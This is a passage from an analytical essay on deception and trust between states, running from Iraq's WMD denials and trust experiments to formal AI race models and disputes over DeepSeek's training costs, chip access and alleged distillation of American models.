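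Braut-Hegghammer's other explanation is that Saddam could not easily make his subordinates cooperate. In 1991 Kamel said he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes. Later the government had to get such material back from people it had taught to hide it. In 1997 the new head of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, made his employees certify, on pain of death, that they had no weapons documents. They then turned in rooms full of such documents.

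Iraq's leaders did not fully trust their own denials either. Huwaysh, an Iraqi minister, recalled that in 2001 Saddam asked him, "Do you have any programs going on that I don't know about". After President George W. Bush threatened Iraq at the UN in September 2002, Saddam asked his ministers what inspectors could possibly find "when we have nothing". Huwaysh began to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something from him, because he could not see why the United States would make such threats without irrefutable evidence. American confidence rested partly on Iraq's old lies, so those lies had helped make Huwaysh doubt a true statement.

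A government that had hidden alarming test results from an AI system would face a similar choice. Disclosing them would help its rival avoid the same fault, but would also show that the government's earlier assurances had been false. The longer it waited, the more false assurances it would have to admit.

### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

Another explanation is that Saddam wanted to be doubted. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives. According to Duelfer, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had deliberately left the impression that he might still have such weapons, to deter Iran. He compared the effect of the UN inspections to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm. If inspectors announced that Iraq had no such weapons, Iran would learn how weak Iraq was.

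This account would have appealed to Saddam, who cared about his place in history, because it makes him look clever rather than mistaken. The supporting testimony is weak. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said that Saddam liked to say that the "better part of war was deceiving", but also that he never revealed he was deceiving the world about these weapons. Duelfer warned that detainees feared prosecution, discussed the investigators' questions with each other, and tended to blame the dead.

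A policy of ambiguity would also have been strange, since Iraq kept saying officially that it had disarmed. Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a serious long-term danger but not an immediate one, and they expected to have warning of any invasion. In December 2002 Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate completely with the inspectors, which would have ended any remaining ambiguity.

Some scholars think Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly because he feared for his life. To find hidden documents, the inspectors had to investigate the organisations that guarded him. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports, for example, that in late 1998 Saddam refused to let inspectors into a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he believed they could reveal his location to American bombers. A former official said there was nothing hidden there.

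Saddam's fear for his safety explains the obstruction better than the supposed bluff does, because it accounts for the places Iraq chose to protect. He may still have welcomed Iran's uncertainty once it existed. He certainly encouraged his own generals to believe in hidden weapons. Before December 2002 he hinted to them that he had "something in his hand" and told them to concentrate on their own duties. When he finally told them there were no such weapons, morale dropped rapidly.

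### The last inspections

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to make a full declaration and admit inspectors everywhere. Iraq delivered the declaration on 7 December. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), published two weeks later, cited Iraq's earlier "incomplete and misleading" declarations as one reason for continuing concern.

Between 27 November and 18 March, inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which they had never visited before. They found that Iraq had committed a violation by building 76 Al Samoud II missiles, a type that had flown 183 km in tests. Iraq began destroying them on 1 March. But in February the chief inspector, Hans Blix, had reported no evidence of remaining banned weapons or significant programmes. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*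 (2004), which introduces extracts from Duelfer's findings, notes that the Iraq Survey Group confirmed this assessment.

A fruitless search is more reassuring when the searchers were likely to find something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Iraq is unarmed. If inspectors would find hidden weapons 60% of the time, finding none raises that chance to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only 10% of the time, finding none raises it to just 53%. Iraq's concealment in the 1990s had therefore weakened the evidence from inspections as well as from its own statements.

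Iraqi efforts to comply could also look like cheating. In January 2003 officials warned Republican Guard commanders that they would be responsible if inspectors found anything, and the commanders set up committees to check that no trace of old weapons remained. A satellite or telephone tap could easily pick up such a search without revealing its purpose. In February US Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council recordings of Iraqi officers discussing forbidden ammunition, and presented them as proof of concealment. Iraq was also moving ordinary military equipment to protect it from cruise missiles. Former deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz said the committee in charge never thought this would look suspicious.

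Iraq did hide some things, but they were other secrets. Huwaysh told his managers to hide documents about conventional arms that Iraq had bought illegally from companies in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

### Did the evidence decide the war?

Better evidence that Iraq had disarmed would have prevented the invasion only if the American government was willing to be persuaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. The "security school" holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and from Iraq's links to terrorists. The "hegemony school" holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal democracy. If the hegemony school is right, proof of disarmament would have removed the best public argument for war but not the main reason for it.

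The timing gives some support to the hegemony school. The case against Iraq over its weapons did not become much stronger after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, in which Iraq had no part. Duelfer thought that without those attacks Saddam might still have been in power in 2004. But the timing also fits the security school, because a frightened government may act on a risk it used to tolerate.

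Suppose American leaders initially thought there was an even chance that Iraq was armed, and were willing to go to war over a 10% chance. A denial would have satisfied them only if *l* was below about 0.11, meaning that an armed Iraq would admit to its weapons about eight times out of nine. Nobody would believe that of a government with so much to lose. With leaders that fearful, a denial would not have been enough even from a state with an honest record.

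The historian Samuel Helfont notes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (2023) that Bush and his officials also claimed that Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda, the group behind the 2001 attacks. Iraq had no active ties to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Saddam's record with the inspectors does little to explain that mistake, which suggests that American leaders were too ready to believe the worst. Most plausibly, Iraq's lies made the case for war much easier to argue, but the decision also depended on fear and ambition in Washington. If Iraq had kept full records of what it destroyed in 1991, it might have won over more of the Security Council without changing Bush's mind.

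### Can trust recover after a lie?

Iraq behaved badly and lied over the same period, so we cannot tell from its history which did more damage to trust. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) separated the two in an experiment with 262 people, almost all aged between 19 and 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

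The researchers invented the partners and set each one to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants learned their partner's choice even in rounds when they kept their money. Half also received false messages before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, some received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

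The lies worked at first. Among participants who later received neither a promise nor an apology, the false messages raised the chance of passing money in the second round by 35 percentage points. In the third round, after two betrayals, deceived and undeceived participants were equally unwilling to pass. When the partner then began to behave well, the undeceived participants recovered their trust much faster. By the sixth round, deceived participants were 36 points less likely to pass than undeceived ones.

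Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers". They estimated that about 89% of undeceived participants would eventually pass their money, compared with about 52% of deceived ones. But these estimates come from extending a fitted curve beyond the end of the game. The experiment itself shows only that a large gap remained after four rounds of good behaviour.

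Deception also made later promises less effective. A promise before the third round raised passing by 58 points among people who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had. In the long term, good conduct alone restored as much trust as good conduct with a promise. The apology made no measurable difference, but it was brief and did not mention the lies.

The researchers also calculated what the partners would have earned if they had been real. Averaged over all versions of the game, a partner who lied would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, against $8.53 for one who took the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round, against $6.48. Lying would have earned about $7 extra in the first two rounds and then lost about $2.50 a round, so the gain would have been gone after three more rounds.

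A game like this can show that a lie adds to the harm done by the bad conduct it accompanies, because the researchers kept everything else the same. It cannot show how large the effect would be between governments, which have spies and armies, change leaders, and deal with each other for decades rather than an afternoon. Schniter and Sheremeta (2012), in *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, came a step closer to real life by letting participants decide whether to break their promises.

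Trust was also easier to regain in the experiment than it would be in international politics. Every participant saw the partner's later good behaviour, which Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledged made recovery easier. Iraq's most important good behaviour was destroying its weapons, which it did where no inspector could see.

### Do states have reputations for honesty?

Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge each other by their past honesty. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that they do. In her theory, a state caught bluffing has more trouble getting others to believe its next threat. Governments therefore often concede minor issues instead of bluffing, so that others will believe them on important ones. One of her examples is China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American forces advanced. The warning was true, but American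 leaders dismissed it, which Sartori attributes partly to earlier threats over Taiwan that China had not carried out.

Daryl Press reached the opposite conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in several crises, and found that they looked mainly at the opponent's present military power and at what it had at stake. Khrushchev, for example, repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. Press found that Western leaders took him more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, though they should have taken him less seriously each time if past conduct mattered most.

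The two theories partly concern different questions. Press studied threats, which are statements about what a state will do, and outsiders can judge those from the state's forces and interests. Iraq's denial was a statement about a hidden fact. Outsiders had less evidence for judging it, so they had more reason to consult Iraq's record, and many did so openly.

But Press's reasoning also applies here. An armed Iraq would have had strong reason to deny its weapons in 2002, because admitting them would probably have meant war. So *l* would be close to 1 whatever Iraq had said in the past, and a state that had never lied would have had the same difficulty. A reputation for honesty can make a denial credible only if others think the state would sometimes tell the truth even when that would harm it.

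Past honesty is therefore likely to help most when the speaker would gain little by lying. A government that had reported its AI accidents accurately could expect rivals to believe its next accident report. Rivals would have much less reason to believe the same government if it denied having a secret military model, because a government that had one would also deny it.

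## Race models: does hiding progress make AI safer?

A government might argue that hiding its AI progress makes everyone safer. Since 2013, several researchers have built mathematical models of races in which developers gain speed by neglecting precautions. In some of these models, a disaster is less likely when competitors know less about each other. But the models compare informed competitors with uninformed ones, not with deceived ones, so applying them to lying requires a further argument.

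### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be states, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

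A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to *μ*, which determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a great deal if *μ* is 0.5 but much less if it is 4.

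Armstrong and colleagues found a Nash equilibrium for each of three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the first condition, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The cut also adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

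When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions, while weak ones have to take risks with safety. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

When all capabilities are public, the safety of the leading team depends on the gap Δ between it and the second team. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. In all three conditions, a result above 1 means full safety.

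### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The chance of a disaster is the average of the winner's risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams, the equations of Armstrong and colleagues simplify to these:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(2*e*) | 1 − *μ*/(2*e*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ 2*e* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *e*)), or (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²) if *μ* ≥ 1 + *e* |
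| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/(3*e*), or *e*(3*μ* − *e*)/(3*μ*²) if *μ* ≥ *e* |

Putting in some numbers shows how much the conditions differ:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know nothing | They know their own capability | They know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

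Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell whether it needs to take risks.

As *μ* rises, risk falls faster under private knowledge than under public knowledge. If teams know only their own capability, a serious risk arises only when even the winner is weak, and the chance of this falls with the square of *μ*. If everything is public, the risk comes from the teams being close in capability, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to *μ*. When *μ* doubles from 2 to 4 at full enmity, the risk falls to a quarter under private knowledge but only to a little over half under public knowledge.

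When enmity is moderate and recklessness gives a team a large advantage, as in the fourth row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information in such cases, and to keep it secret when enmity is high or skill matters more than recklessness.

The result about complete ignorance has little practical use for a government that already knows its own test results. Such a government can choose only whether to share them with its rival, and in the model, whether sharing raises or lowers the risk depends on the circumstances. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in the model and usually lowers it.

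### When luck helps decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Each of their two states again trades safety against performance, which is capability minus safety. If the states' performances are *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub>, state A wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>A</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>))), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

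When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety helps little, so neither state does much of it. The race usually becomes more dangerous as luck matters less. The effect of learning a rival's capability then depends on how close the two states are. If they discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the weaker state has little hope of winning and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. Both cut safety to gain a small edge if they discover they are close.

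The balance between these effects depends on decisiveness (*m*). In one calculation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge was more dangerous than public knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and less dangerous above that. Secrecy is therefore safer between hostile states that are likely to be close in capability, when a small advantage almost settles the race. Openness is safer when luck plays a large part or the true gap is wide.

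In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that sharing information about capabilities poses no danger "unless the race is highly decisive". They noted that leading AI companies regularly published capabilities results and still invested heavily in safety, which the original race model would not predict. This is weak evidence against that model, because companies may invest in safety to satisfy customers or regulators.

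Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are likely to see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress and are confident about the main technical facts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it was keeping its research secret. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about AI and cited experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so by their test the race is probably more decisive now.

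They also matched four historical cases to the model. The missile gap is their example of a supposed large gap under private information, and it led the United States to build up its arsenal. Sputnik's launch revealed a small gap, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, put a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided setting off a race. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have accepted a treaty that forbids them to build any.

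These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. South Africa was not racing a rival of similar strength, and states had many other reasons to sign the treaty.

### What a believed lie would do

Neither of these models includes false claims, but their equations can illustrate how one might affect a race. Suppose state A has a capability of 0.8, state B has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The state with the higher score always wins, and A wins ties.

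If both states know the true gap of 0.2, A chooses safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the weaker state's safety is then (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which here is 0.2. Both states score 0.4, A wins, and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

Now suppose B knows its own capability but relies on what A tells it about the gap between them. B chooses the safety level that would suit the gap it believes in. A knows what B believes and takes as many precautions as it can while still winning.

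| What A claims | Gap B believes in | B's safety | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| An understated lead | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| An overstated lead | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |

If state A understates its lead over state B, the race becomes more dangerous, because B thinks it has nearly caught up and takes fewer precautions. A then has to take fewer too. Overstating the lead has the opposite effect.

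If Δ is the true gap and *D* is the gap B believes in, the chance of a disaster is 1 − Δ − *D*(1 − *e*)/*e*, as long as *D* is no larger than *e* and the result is not negative. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the last term disappears. B then takes no precautions whatever it believes, so in this illustration A's lie about the gap makes no difference.

The benefit of overstating also depends on B choosing the level of precautions in the table. B has no strong reason to choose exactly that level, because it expects to lose and its own precautions make no difference to what it expects to receive. If B took no precautions at all, A could manage a safety level of only 0.2 whatever it claimed, and the chance of a disaster would be 80%.

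### Rivals who gamble when they fall behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, found that the weaker state in a race may gamble. Overstating a lead may therefore fail to calm a rival, even if it persuades the rival that it can't win. In each period of the paper's model, a state can wait and learn more or try to use the technology at once. Using the most powerful version it can build is riskier than using a weaker version it understands better, so a state that catches up can achieve the same performance more safely.

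Suppose, as a simplification, that B is sure to lose if it waits. B's enmity, *e*, measures how bad losing is for it, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. If B acts now, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Acting is better when *e* is greater than *d* ÷ (*p* + *d*). With a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, B should act if its enmity is above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 5%, its enmity has to be above 0.67.

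B is therefore most dangerous when it is behind but still capable and badly wants to stop A from winning. Under those conditions, Stafford and colleagues found that a tie can be safer than a gap. The two earlier models don't show this because the states in them choose only once and cannot wait and learn.

An exaggerated lead could therefore push B into acting early. To make B give up, A might have to claim a lead so large that B couldn't win even by gambling, and B is less likely to believe a claim that large. Stafford and colleagues assumed that each state can see how much the other knows, so applying their model to false claims goes beyond their results.

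*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that falling behind makes competitors reckless. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But the races were short, the risk fell only on the person who took it, and the researchers had not preregistered the analyses that produced this finding.

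Stafford and colleagues' model also suggests that false reassurance can be dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, states always use their most powerful version if the chance of a disaster each time is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can settle on holding back or using a weaker version. Suppose the true figure is 25% but state A persuades state B that it is 15%. B might then stop being cautious even though the technology was no safer.

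### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Openness is also useful when states can slow down in response to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. They noted that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Advancing continually risks a disaster that would end all profits for both companies. When this risk is high enough, each company would rather stop, but only if the other does too.

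If two rival companies can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and do the same. If there is a delay before the rival finds out, the company that stops first falls behind while still exposed to the danger its rival is creating. When the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both to race until a disaster happens.

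In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing leads to a disaster after an average of one unit of time, and this outcome becomes possible only if news takes an average of more than 15 units to arrive. Secrecy would therefore have to be very effective to cause the problem by itself.

Distrust makes the problem worse. Fudenberg and Koh next supposed that a rival might be a type that never stops racing. If each company thinks this very likely, both race until disaster. If they trust each other more, either stopping at once or racing for ever can be an equilibrium. At high levels of trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race for ever.

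Faster news doesn't always help when trust is limited. In the numerical example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. They can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but they always race if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. In that range, each company loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will follow quickly.

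In this model, news that a rival has stopped is always true. If a state could falsely claim to have stopped, its rival would have less reason to respond to a real halt, so such a lie could do more harm than saying nothing.

A later model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets developers pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which developers can increase capability. A disaster is possible only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. Two developers can therefore avoid the risk by advancing together at speed *g*, a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. When the danger from getting ahead of safety research is low, the developers race. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either outcome is possible.

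Secrecy makes restraint harder because a developer can abandon it without its rival noticing. Suppose a new system stays hidden for a time *L* before its developer releases it. A developer that secretly moves at full speed while its rival keeps to a fraction *g* of that speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond. If *g* is one half, the lead equals three months of full-speed work when *L* is six months, and a year when *L* is two years.

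These results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do, so it can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to compete. States that can watch each other and respond can also use that knowledge to support restraint.

### Could deceit serve safety?

In the example of states A and B, overstating the lead cut the chance of a disaster from 60% to 50%. This is the strongest case in the models for lying about capability, and it depends on three conditions.

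The lie works only if B believes it. But A gains if B thinks A's lead is larger, whatever the true gap is. In the example, A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5. B can work this out, so it should ignore the claim, for the reason Fearon gave about cheap talk. Believing this particular lie would raise B's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.25, but B has no way of knowing that.

The lie also has to stay hidden until the race is over. Suppose B learns the truth after A has fixed its safety at 0.5, which gives A a score of 0.3. B can then win by cutting its safety to just below 0.3. Winning this way is worth almost 0.3 to B, compared with 0.25 if it lets A win, so B does it, and the chance of a disaster rises to just over 70%. If B discovers the lie in this way with probability *q*, the overall chance of a disaster is about 50% + 20% × *q*. The lie makes the race safer only if *q* is below one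 half.

A's behaviour could reveal the lie. A state with a real lead of 0.3 would choose safety of 0.6, but A can't go above 0.5 and still win. If A chose 0.6 to hide the lie, its score would fall to 0.2 and B would win with safety of 0.3. The chance of a disaster would then be 70%, higher than if A had told the truth.

Finally, the lie must not spoil an agreement. Suppose that if A were honest, the two states would have a probability *a* of agreeing that the winner will take every precaution. The chance of a disaster would then be 60% × (1 − *a*). If *a* is more than one in six, this is below the 50% chance with the lie, so a lie that rules out agreement makes disaster more likely, even if B never discovers it. A might have to refuse an agreement because its inspectors would reveal the true gap. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could similarly interfere with building trust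 and make agreements harder to reach.

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how people handle these choices. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and can do research in public or in secret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

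Deception was common. In most games, players behaved badly in private while condemning the same behaviour in public. For example, a company would sign a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then secretly advance it anyway. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually tried to break the agreement.

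Secrets often did not last, because players regularly stole research through cyber attacks. The success of a secret project often depended on whether its owner could keep hackers out. A theft late in the game could suddenly let a rival catch up. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

Openness did not prevent racing either. When all research was public, the technology companies almost always tried to advance as fast as possible, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect of close competitors. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggested this might be because players had to build up military forces in public but could often develop cyber power in private.

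The games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The people who ran the game and reported on it had also helped design it, and they filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour they observed. Players could make secret moves, and after a treaty the person running the game could ask each side privately whether it wanted to cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put less effort into verification.

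## Chinese AI companies and the dispute over chips and copying

American officials and companies accuse Chinese AI developers of using chips they were not allowed to buy and of training their models on the outputs of American models. The Chinese government rejects the accusations about copying. The formal models of AI races deal with whether states know how capable their rivals are, but this dispute is more about how companies made the Chinese systems than about what those systems can do.

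### What DeepSeek's cost figure covered

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it wrote that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which the American company Nvidia had designed for China to comply with export controls. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and calculated a cost of $5.576 million. It said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

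A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version trained to reason step by step. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors around the world sold technology shares for fear that cheap Chinese models would threaten companies such as Nvidia. Many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1, or even everything DeepSeek had spent. It looked small next to the cost of training OpenAI's models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put at "much more" than $100 million.

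Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's wider spending in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*, they thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s, which Nvidia could not sell to China. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs it.

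DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The figures in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3's base model into R1 | DeepSeek |
| $5.576 million | V3's official training run | DeepSeek |
| More than $500 million | Chips | SemiAnalysis |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers | SemiAnalysis |

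The last figure is rough, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, another summary of the same research, gives it as $1.3 billion.

All four figures could be true. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. If 50,000 equally fast chips ran continuously, they would do the same work in 56 hours. A company with that many chips could easily spend far more on failed experiments than on one successful run, so a competitor hoping to repeat DeepSeek's success would need much more than $6 million.

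### Was the figure false or only narrow?

DeepSeek's figure would be false if the run had taken, say, 10 million hours. Outsiders can partly check the figure. Training a model takes roughly six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, calculations. Dividing by the 2.664 million hours of the main training stage gives about 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip, which is only about a third of the H800's rated speed at a standard level of precision.

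Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by an American research group, uses the same method and concludes that DeepSeek's numbers are "if anything high". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a separate set of formulas and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's model also took far less computing time than Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

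These checks make a large lie about the training run unlikely, but they rely on DeepSeek's own figure for how many tokens it used. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model but not the training tokens, and twice as many tokens would have needed about twice as much computing.

The $5.576 million figure is best described as true but narrow. It would be a misleading truth only if DeepSeek had chosen it to make people believe something false, but DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph what the figure left out. DeepSeek did little to correct the misunderstanding in 2025, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely disappeared from public view.

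### Why a company might hide its chips

In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side has published purchase records that would settle the matter. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used an older chip, the A100, for early experiments on a smaller model. The United States restricted A100 sales to China in 2022, but DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have bought the chips earlier, so owning them does not prove a violation.

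A company that admitted using smuggled chips would invite sanctions and expose its suppliers. Even a company that had obeyed the law might prefer to say nothing, because news of a large stock could lead Washington to ban the type of chip it relied on. Washington had already banned the H800 in 2023.

Officials learn less from a company's secrecy about its chips when law-abiding companies are secretive too. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has smuggled chips, and that a smuggler would always keep its hardware secret. If only 20% of law-abiding companies kept theirs secret, secrecy would raise the estimate to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68%. If 90% did, the estimate would rise only to 32%, and an official who treated every secretive company as a smuggler would be wrong about two times in three.

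Suspicion can still lead to tighter rules, which give companies more to hide. CTV News reported that in the summer of 2026 the US Commerce Department was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, were using advanced American chips illegally. In November Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to chips.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes Liang as saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is more credible than a denial because it helped the American case for keeping the controls, so he had little reason to say it to Americans if it was false. He may, however, have wanted sympathy or support from his own government.

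### The distillation charges

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems. Distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a difficult question once and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

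Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries, as Lawfare reports. That summer, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions.

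On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes companies getting around regional restrictions through unofficial resellers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

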